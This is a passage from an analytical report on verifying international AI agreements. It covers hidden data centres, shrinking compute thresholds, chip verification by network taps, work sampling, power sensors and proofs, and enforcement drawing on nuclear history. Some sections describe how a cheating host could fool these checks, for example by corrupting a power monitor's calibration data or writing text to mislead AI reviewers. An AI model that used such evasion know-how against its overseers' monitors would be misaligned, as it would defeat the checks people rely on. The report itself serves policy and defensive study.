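Informants are another source of evidence, as they were in Iraq and Iran. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest protecting and paying people who report hidden sites. They cite an American programme that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in financial cases. Three informants together received $83 million after the investment bank Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement. A government might stop its engineers from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regularly interviewing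 them in person.

Insiders help most in finding large sites, because more people know about them. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87 per cent if 200 people know, but 10 per cent if only ten do.

Inspectors can also follow purchases. A data centre needs electrical transformers, cooling and network equipment as well as chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests asking the suppliers for their records. Banks already report suspicious payments to governments, and could also report large purchases of AI hardware. The paper also suggests comparing buildings with their designs to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

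Intelligence agencies can combine all this with intercepted messages and their own informers. Vibration sensors may help confirm an underground site, but only if someone already knows roughly where to put them. Nobody outside the agencies can say how small a site they could find. The nuclear record is mixed, since foreign intelligence exposed Iran's plant at Fordow but missed most of Iraq's programme.

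### Better methods need fewer chips

All these sizes are for today's training methods, which keep improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests of AI on a single scale, which let them compare models from different years, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a result takes C operations today, it will take C/6ᵗ operations after t years. For a result that takes 10²⁶ today, this gives

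| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Power of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 23,000 | 23 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 4 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 640 | 0.6 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 110 | 0.1 MW |

Within three years, the site needed would shrink from one that satellites would probably notice to the size of a container. At the slower rate that Scher and colleagues cite, with computing needs falling to a third each year, this would take almost five years.

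The true rate at which AI training is becoming more efficient is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and they left out the later stages of training, which have brought much of the recent progress.

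Many improvements also help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A hidden project with few chips might therefore gain less than the leading companies from new methods, and the sites in the table might shrink more slowly.

Even so, leading models already need less computing than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these were ahead of every earlier model, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). By the arithmetic above, 23,000 H100s or fewer could train such a model in 100 days, few enough that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site. Kaplan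 says only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more. A secret project would also need Anthropic's unpublished methods, but it could discover or steal them.

### Lowering the limit or slowing the research

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. If reaching the same abilities each year takes a sixth of the previous year's computation, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations in about two and a half years to keep covering them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had since June recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for domestic rules instead of 10²⁶, which would miss some capable models.

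Each reduction in a threshold brings more people under the rules. If inspectors had to watch every data centre above 0.1 megawatts instead of 10, they would have at least 10,000 to cover instead of at most about 1,300. The number of models above a fixed threshold is also expected to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising a threshold saves work, but better methods are a reason to lower it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes using thresholds only to pick out models for closer study, updating them and combining them with other measures. This approach suits a regulator with access to the models more than an inspector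 looking for a hidden one.

Governments could instead try to slow the development of better algorithms. The AI Futures Project's plan would let permitted computing grow but restrict new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, can spread to secret projects. This would keep monitored developers ahead of hidden ones. Scher and colleagues would ban research on new algorithms outright. Ideas are harder to inspect than buildings, so either rule would be harder to verify than limits on chips. Either would also block improvements that make AI cheaper for ordinary users.

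A milder version would limit how much computing companies spend on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, show that this work is hard to define. Counting everything an AI company does would be simple, but it would stop safety research too. In their narrower definition, they deliberately count some harmless work as forbidden and do not try hard to classify work that uses little computing. Companies could therefore develop a clever idea outside the limit if it needed only small experiments. Davidson's point makes this somewhat less worrying, since methods that help only in large training runs are difficult to develop without large experiments.

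Other proposals would measure the models instead of the computing. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that later training can greatly improve a model without changing this number. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Anthropic would rather combine several tests and give independent evaluators access to its work. Such measurements could correct a computing limit that had become too generous, but evaluators can only test models they know about.

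Starting to track new chips early would help whichever of these remedies governments chose, because inspectors may later have to search for any chip that a factory sells without a record. That search becomes harder as the number of chips needed to break the rules falls.

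## Could inspectors tell what AI chips are doing?

Inspectors have to find the chips and also learn what they are computing. For example, a rival may want to check a state's claim that one of its data centres only answers users' questions, or only trains models below an agreed limit. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is doing without special tools. Several governments already require AI companies to report on their own systems, but the UN's scientific advisory board points out that such reports do not replace outside checks.

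An inspection could expose the host's valuable secrets. A model's weights fit on a few disks, and a rival that copied them would have the model without paying to train it. Training data, code and customers' messages are confidential too. Inspectors therefore have to check the host's declaration without seeing most of the evidence for it.

### Four questions

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions:

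- Did the chips really do the declared work?
- Does the declared work obey the rules?
- Did the declared chips also do something else?
- Are there other chips that nobody declared?

A cheat has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the easiest. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 40 per cent of the time, a well-informed cheat would hide a data centre and face a 40 per cent risk of being caught.

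In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to answer the first question for training. Training changes a model's weights a little at every step. In Shavit's scheme, the chips save a snapshot of the weights from time to time, and the developer keeps a log of the data and code. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random, start from the snapshot at the beginning of each stretch, repeat the declared steps and check whether they arrive at the snapshot at the end. This takes little computation, because they repeat only a small part of the run. But the host will not put its weights on a rival's computer, and the rival will not trust a result computed on the host's.

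### Recording the traffic

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way around this problem that could be added to existing data centres. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government works with all its companies and has some of the world's best hackers. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, only simple optical parts that both can examine under a microscope, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres.

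Avoiding shared chips complicates the design, but shared chips are hard to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

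The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Once the host has handed over a hash, it cannot alter the data without inspectors noticing. Recording works as follows:

1. Questions enter a group of chips by cable, and answers leave the same way. A device called a network tap reads everything that passes.
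2. The tap calculates hashes of this traffic without interpreting it.
3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the host and the inspectors receive identical copies. The host calculates the same hashes from its own records, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The host stores the original traffic and keeps a list of which task each part belongs to.

Network taps are common equipment. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, has used 60 of them to record trading traffic. Unusually, a tap used to verify an agreement must satisfy two parties who each suspect the other of tampering with it.

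A host could try to smuggle information past the tap in the exact timing of its messages or in the arbitrary numbers that computers attach to them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that changes the timing and overwrites the numbers. The replacements come from a procedure like a joint coin toss, so neither side can choose them. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

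### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can check the recorded work at any time while the host still has the data:

1. They pick some hashes at random and send them over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data centre.
2. The host supplies the matching traffic and whatever the computers need to repeat the work, including the model's weights.
3. At least three computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes. Each then repeats the calculation and tests whether the work obeyed the rules.
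4. The computers compare their results. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and the data stay inside.

Each side's trusted computer can be small and slow because it can pass the heavy calculation to a fast, untrusted chip. The trusted computer sends that chip the inputs but withholds the output the host claimed, so a rigged chip cannot produce a matching output without doing the calculation.

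If the data are missing or do not match their hash, the host has failed the check. An answer that differs from the declared one is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the room until both sides have investigated. A dishonest inspector could exploit this rule by deliberately causing faults, since each can reveal one bit of information. The two sides would therefore agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

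### How many samples are enough?

Suppose that the host has falsely declared 1 per cent of the work in the log. The chance that n random samples include at least some of it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63 per cent for 100 samples and 95 per cent for 300. The size of the data centre does not appear in the formula, so 300 samples give the same assurance about a thousand tasks or a billion.

The size does affect what a cheat could do with the remaining share. The next table combines Cankaya's sampling figures with the example of a data centre that has 200,000 H100s running at half speed. It assumes that every task in the log uses the same amount of computing.

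| Samples without a violation | Largest false share still plausible (95% confidence) | Number of chips this represents | Time those chips need for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5,900 | 4 days |
| 300 | 0.99% | 2,000 | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 600 | 39 days |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 200 | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 | 386 days |

Inspectors who take only 300 samples could miss a project big enough to break the strictest proposed limit in under two weeks. To enforce that limit, they need thousands of samples. They can spread these out, since 100 samples a day for a month give the same assurance as 3,000 at once, as long as the cheating continues all month.

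### Where the calculation fails

Sampling the log can only test work that the log records. If the chips secretly train a model overnight and send nothing out, the taps have nothing to record. Cankaya argues that secret work is of little use if its results cannot leave the building. Guards and cameras would stop people from carrying disks out, while filters, shielding and jamming would weaken signals sent by radio, sound or power cable.

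Cankaya thinks that limiting such leaks to under about a thousand bits a second is much more realistic than stopping them. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights of 8 bits each would take 25 years to leak, while a page of text would take less than half a minute. This limit could therefore protect a secret model, but not a short account of what its owners had learned from it.

Inspectors can also compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. If a data centre could have completed 100 units of work in a day and its declarations account for only 90, the host has to explain the other 10. A host might hide the gap by declaring deliberately inefficient software, so inspectors would need a good idea of how fast each task should run.

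Honest work may also give slightly different results when repeated, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order in which AI chips add numbers may depend, for instance, on how many requests they handle together.

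If inspectors accepted small differences, a cheat could hide false work among them. If this tolerance made each check only half as likely to recognise false work, 300 samples would give a 78 per cent chance of detection instead of 95. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a better method, which predicts the rounding and reproduces it exactly in software. The host has to record details such as the type of chip and the number of requests it handled together. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a model with about 4 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have, and the software still needs to be faster.

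Rare technical faults would also cause false alarms. If inspectors repeat 3,000 tasks a day and one honest task in 10,000 fails to match, they will see about 110 false alarms a year. A government would soon wreck the agreement if it treated every alarm as cheating, but dismissing them all would give cheats an excuse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly thorough investigations, the last of which would establish whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate violation.

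### Features inside the chips

The chips could keep the records themselves. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Some, including recent Nvidia chips, also have confidential computing, which lets an agreed program process data while hiding it from everyone else. With both features, a chip could sign a record of which model it ran and on what data. The Oxford group considers Nvidia's confidential computing good enough for work that is not very sensitive.

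These features would show what a chip did more directly than any other method, but skilled attackers have often defeated them. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in this kind of technology from Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

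Designers could also make chips that refuse to run without a regularly renewed licence. This would even work on chips in hidden data centres, but whoever issued the licences could use them to shut down a rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

### Inspectors, cameras and cables

Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart. Cameras show whether anyone has moved a chip, but not what it is computing. Inspectors can restrict what the chips can do by controlling the cables between them, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while sending text to users takes very little.

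Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could run models that answer questions but could not be used efficiently in a large training run, and inspectors would not have to see any code. If the chips were H100s running at half speed, one group working alone would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ operations and five years to reach 10²⁵. The method therefore suits a moderate limit on training operations better than the strictest one.

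### Measuring the power supply

An AI chip draws electricity in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the electricity supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. It caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had inserted between permitted tasks, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

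At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One false alarm is too few to establish the true rate, but even a rate a thousand times lower would mean 11 an hour. Inspectors could use the alarms to decide which work to repeat, but not to accuse anyone.

A dishonest host could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work. In Kimpson's test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss training that ran alongside permitted work, and its alarms gave no sign of the problem. It still recognised training that ran alone, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. Kimpson used a very small model and did not test a host that adjusted its disguises to fool this monitor.

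### Proofs without a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A host could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. Inspectors would then not need their own computer in the building.

These proofs take a great deal of computing. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a chip needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed about 2,000 word fragments correctly, while the ordinary calculation should take well under a second. A host can do less computing by proving only a sample of its calculations. With 100 chips, it could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, violations in more than 0.028 per cent of calculations.

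Current proofs use whole numbers and do not exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips. Most also require the host to reveal the model's general design. Like samples from the log, they would not detect work that the host never declared.

### Switching the chips off

Inspectors can confirm that a chip is idle much more easily than they can determine what a running chip is doing. They can disconnect the power, seal the cabinets and watch them with cameras, without learning any secrets. Because the owner cannot use the chips while they are shut down, this method suits a complete pause or a data centre under suspicion, but not normal business.

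Before the chips restart, inspectors may want to make sure that no forbidden model remains in the chips' memory. They can fill the memory with random data and then ask for parts of it back. If all the random data are still there, the memory has no room for a model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of chips and hours for the group's disks. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun testing the method.

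### How six layers could support one another

Baker and colleagues combine the technical methods with information from people. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle address all four questions.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chips | Most detailed record of the work | Open to attack, and hard to repair |
| Network taps | Simpler versions can go into existing data centres | The best versions need new hardware beside the chips |
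| Power and other sensors, with repeated samples of work | Can reveal activity beyond the declared work | Imprecise, and requires a secure computer for the repeats |
| Whistleblower programmes | Need little new technology | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Need little new technology | Depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | May work without the host's consent | Hard for other states to check |

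Repeating samples of the logged work can show that the log is accurate but not that it is complete. Sensors may detect extra activity without identifying it. Human sources help protect these technical checks from tampering, because secretly changing a chip's design or rewiring a data centre takes people, any of whom might talk. Meta, for example, listed 222 core contributors to its Llama 3 models, and OpenAI listed 85 for GPT-4. These numbers may fall as AI does more of the engineering, leaving fewer potential informants.

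Baker and colleagues designed the six layers to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would forbid even a run that needs only about 230 H100s for 100 days. A run that small might fall within the sensors' margin of error, and few people would need to know about it. Chip features and taps might still catch it, but those layers need the most development. A state that wants a very low limit therefore needs better methods than the six layers were meant to provide.

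### How ready are these methods?

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that states could start using the human layers with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought that checking data centres could become possible within a few years, given a serious effort. It would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. They were more doubtful about detailed rules for small AI devices, such as those in weapons, because of political obstacles.

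Scher and Thiergart first wrote in November 2024 that they expected most methods to need years of research. The exception was a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check its work. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In June 2026 Cankaya still listed important parts that nobody had built or demonstrated, including a traffic-cleaning gateway hard-wired into a chip. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account that Cankaya reviewed, also says that many pieces need extensive work.

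The 2026 experiments support parts of these designs. Kimpson's sensor worked on one chip, and software reproduced the rounding of a small model. Neither was tested in a working data centre against a determined opponent, so the experiments provide little evidence of how a complete system would perform.

Progress has been slow partly because few people have worked on it. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure processors of this kind. That is a small fraction of the IAEA's yearly budget for nuclear verification.

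Any device also has to be acceptable in both Washington and Beijing, and each will suspect equipment that the other designed alone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings together Chinese and Western researchers to discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. It divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Inspections and interviews presumably belong to the first, zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and taps and chip features to the third. The paper describes the three as complementary and varying in maturity. It does not commit either government, and Shih, Song and colleagues expect more research, testing and talks with officials and industry before anyone can settle on a practical arrangement.

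### What chip checks would miss

Even if inspectors knew exactly what every declared chip had computed, they might not know whether the work was dangerous. They could confirm that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, or that it scored below a set limit on a test of dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues warn that neither result shows that the rule itself is adequate. Inspectors would also find it hard to judge the purpose of the work, as they would with a germ in a laboratory freezer. Cankaya suggests having AI systems read the sampled work and flag suspicious uses, but a host could write text designed to mislead those systems.

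Chip checks would also reveal little about new algorithms, which researchers may find on paper or in experiments too small for any rule to cover. Inspectors would learn of such work only if the people involved understood its importance and were willing to talk about it.

Finally, people can copy a trained model onto other chips. A model with 100 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring every copy in use essential for many agreements, but very difficult. They suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside a closely watched data centre. That would not help with models that developers have already published for anyone to download. Some of these run on the graphics processors in home computers, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out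 of their plan for tracking chips.

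## What can be done about states that refuse or cheat?

Inspectors can report a hidden data centre or a missing stock of uranium, but only governments can close the data centre or seize the uranium. Governments can offer a defiant state help or money, stop trading with it, refuse to sell it what it needs, or attack it. They have to deal with both members that break an agreement and states that never joined.

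### Why it is harder to make states join

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that deterring states from staying out of a treaty is harder than deterring members from cheating. The worst a member can do to the others by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a penalty large enough to keep members from leaving will also keep them from cheating. International law also obliges states to keep the treaties they have joined, but nothing obliges them to join. Barrett finds that many treaties would attract few members even if every member complied.

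Suppose that a state loses 4 units by showing restraint, and that its restraint brings 3 units to every state, including itself. If five states all show restraint, each ends up with 15 − 4 = 11. A state that leaves gets 12, because it still benefits from the other four's restraint and no longer loses the 4 units. The other four could threaten to end their restraint too, but each gets 8 if they continue and nothing if they all stop, so the threat isn't credible. In Barrett's model, only two of the five join.

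Now suppose that there are 150 states, and that a state which restrains itself loses 149 units but brings every state, itself included, 1 unit. If one state leaves the treaty, the other 149 would only break even by carrying on, so their threat to stop is believable. That threat can keep all 150 in the treaty, but each gains only 1 unit from it. In this model, a treaty can keep very many members only when they gain little from it.

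Barrett assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. A state that cheats secretly may gain more than one that leaves openly, because the others keep restraining themselves and make no preparations. Other states get three months' notice when a state leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no notice of a hidden pathogen programme. When one actor could harm everyone, getting states to comply may therefore be as hard as getting them to join.

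### Penalties that hurt the punisher

The simplest way to punish a defector is to stop cooperating too, but this also hurts the punishers, as it does in pollution agreements. Here, to stop cooperating means going ahead with the dangerous technology. A government that answered a rival's virus programme with one of its own would nearly double the risk of an accident, and its own people would share that risk. The threat to retaliate this way is more believable in an AI race if a second project would add little to the danger and a state that held back would fall behind.

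Penalties differ in how much they hurt the country that imposes them. The ozone agreement's trade ban protected its members' own industries. A government that refuses to sell dangerous equipment loses some exports but becomes safer, and one that cuts off aid saves money. Sanctions on a large trading partner are much more expensive, and each country would prefer the others to impose them. An attack hurts the attacker most if the target can hit back, so the threat of one is least believable against a great power.

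### Aid for states that lack the means

Some states fail to do their part because they can't afford it, and penalizing them achieves nothing. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979. Foreign donors and the World Health Organization (WHO) paid $98 million of this, and the countries where the disease was still spreading paid the rest. The United States alone had been losing about $150 million a year to vaccination, quarantine and their side effects, so two years' savings would have covered the whole campaign.

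Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the benefits of eradicating smallpox at more than 400 times the cost, but the money was hard to raise. WHO's members approved the first year's budget of $2.4 million by a very narrow margin. Many governments doubted that eradication was possible, because a similar campaign against malaria was failing. *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which summarises Barrett's analysis, adds that each rich country expected another to pay and that no strong lobby was pressing for the campaign.

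The campaign's inspectors also had unusually free access. Countries everywhere could not safely stop vaccinating until they believed that the disease was gone, so international commissions visited 63 countries to check. Indonesia let its commission go anywhere, read any record and question anyone, and most other countries did the same. They could be this open because they did not want to keep the disease and the visits threatened no military secrets. Aid could similarly help a poor country make its laboratories safer, but it would not dissuade a government that wanted a weapon.

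### Paying the reluctant

A state may be able to do its part but expect to lose by doing so. In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2016; journal version 2020) study when payments can bring such states into an agreement. If all states want the same level of protection, they need no agreement, because each chooses that level anyway. If they differ, the least keen state sets the level for everyone. Without payments, no agreement that raises the level is stable, because the least keen state always does better by leaving. With payments, at least one such agreement is always stable, and sometimes it includes every state.

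Suppose a level of protection Q gives a state a net benefit of bQ − Q²/2, where b is the level it would choose for itself. Three states with ideal levels of 2, 2 and 8 will end up at 2, although their combined benefit is highest at 4. Moving from 2 to 4 would leave each reluctant state 2 units worse off and the keen state 10 units better off, so the keen state can pay the others 3 units each and all three gain. If any of them left, the level would fall back to 2, so they all stay.

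If the ideal levels are 2, 5 and 5 instead, the best joint level is still 4 and the total gain is the same, but the agreement fails. Each keen state knows that if it left, the other would still pay the reluctant one to raise the level to 3.5. By leaving, it would lose only about 0.6 units, before counting the payment it would save. The two keen states will therefore pay at most about 1.25 units in total, but the reluctant state needs 2. The result is a smaller agreement at 3.5, which still achieves most of the benefit. The smallpox donors had a similar problem, since each could hope that another would pay.

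Payments generally work best when one state is exceptionally keen on an agreement and none is exceptionally reluctant. But the world gains most from an agreement when one state is very reluctant, and that is again when payments tend to be least reliable. Caparrós and Finus also assume that states know one another's interests. In practice, a state that expects to be paid for its restraint has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants the weapon, and it may take the money and cheat.

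### Linking restraint to trade

A trade penalty can make states join if enough others impose it. Barrett and Dannenberg tested such penalties with 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. In each round a player could keep 5 units or give them up, which brought 2 units to every member of the group. Keeping them always earned a player 3 units more, so this was a prisoner's dilemma. Groups could then vote to link this choice to trade. Under the link, players traded only with those who had made the same choice, so players who kept their units could retaliate against the contributors who shut them out. Contributing became worthwhile once enough others did it.

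Trade with each partner was worth 3 units in some groups and 1 unit in others. When it was worth 3, a player gained by contributing if at least three others did. When it was worth 1, a player gained only if all four others contributed. In half of the groups in the table, one vote was enough to impose the link. In the other half, the link needed three votes when trade was worth 3 units and four when it was worth 1, and everyone who had voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds. Each row of the table describes 20 groups.

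| Value of trade | Votes needed | Linked after first vote | Linked after last vote | Players contributing in linked groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | One | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| High | Three | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Low | One | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Low | Four | 40% | 75% | 100% |

In groups that ended without the link, only 17 to 36 per cent of players contributed. When trade was worth little and one player could impose the link, coordination failed about half the time, and groups that failed rarely recovered. Another version required a majority but let players who had voted for the link break their promise. Groups in that version did no better than when one vote was enough, so making the promise binding seems to have mattered more than requiring a majority.

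Unlike the students, states have different amounts of trade to lose. A trade penalty puts little pressure on a state that trades with hardly anyone or whose main trading partner refuses to join in. This matters most under the weakest-link rule, because even a small holdout can undo everyone else's restraint.

### Withholding materials and chips

Governments can also refuse to sell a state what it needs to build the technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common limits on sales. Such limits slow a programme and force it to use smugglers, whom the authorities can sometimes catch. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain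 and the United States, and in December it gave up its programme and let inspectors in.

The usual objection to denying a state technology is that it pushes the state to build its own supply. India, cut off from foreign help, developed its own reactors. Iraq turned to calutrons partly because it could make them without the equipment that exporters controlled most tightly. American limits on AI chip exports have given the Chinese government another reason to support domestic chip makers, and smugglers have evaded the limits on a large scale. Self-sufficiency also makes verification harder, because a state that makes its own equipment leaves no foreign sales records for inspectors to follow.

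Cutting off supplies may work for longer with AI chips than with nuclear equipment. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that no country can yet make the most advanced chips alone. They suggest that an agreement could keep production spread out, so that no state or bloc could leave and supply itself. A state that feared being cut off would have good reason to refuse to join, unless the agreement also guaranteed it access to chips.

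### What followed the nuclear violations

After inspectors asked to see its waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council urged it to reconsider but imposed no penalty. In 1994 the United States offered fuel oil and two power reactors, and in return North Korea froze its plutonium production. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, which lasted eight years. But the deal let North Korea put off inspection of its past activities for years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

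The Security Council has imposed sanctions since that test, and from 2016 they covered most of North Korea's exports. They made the programme more expensive, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. China, its main trading partner, has often been unwilling to push the country to the point of collapse, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions. Inspectors returned for less than two years, from 2007 to 2009, and have had no access since. The payments thus achieved more than the sanctions, at least for a time, although by 2006 North Korea already had the bomb, so complying would have meant giving up much more.

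A penalty that continues after a state complies gives it no reason to comply. Iraq disarmed after its defeat in 1991. Inspectors destroyed its nuclear plants and by 1994 had removed all the material it could have used in a bomb, and American investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The Security Council had promised to lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq had disarmed, but in 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States would not agree to this even if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and the inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes that December. They returned in late 2002 under the threat of invasion and reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States still invaded.

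Sanctions on Iran were more successful for a while. They helped bring about a 2015 agreement in which Iran gave up about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and accepted very close monitoring. The United States estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon rose from a few months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless left the agreement in 2018 and renewed American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and restricted inspections in 2021. Sanctions had widened inspectors' access when Iran could expect relief in return, but access shrank after the United States withdrew that relief.

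The air strikes of 2025 and 2026 did heavy damage. On 28 October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. But the strikes also ended inspections there, so nobody can confirm where the enriched uranium is. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. Gharibabadi suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. A truthful report on the damage would help anyone planning another attack, whatever the agency's motive.

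The International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran was already under heavy sanctions and at war, so the referral could add little pressure.

Earlier air strikes had mixed results. Bombing can destroy a plant, but it also gives the target state a reason to hide the next one. After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to the secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed for years. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

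### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Some proposed AI agreements would rely on similar threats. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members respond to a dangerous project with increasingly severe measures, from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, the physical destruction of AI facilities. Members could also use these measures against states that had never joined. Every state would know about the threats in advance, but each government would still have to decide whether to carry them out.

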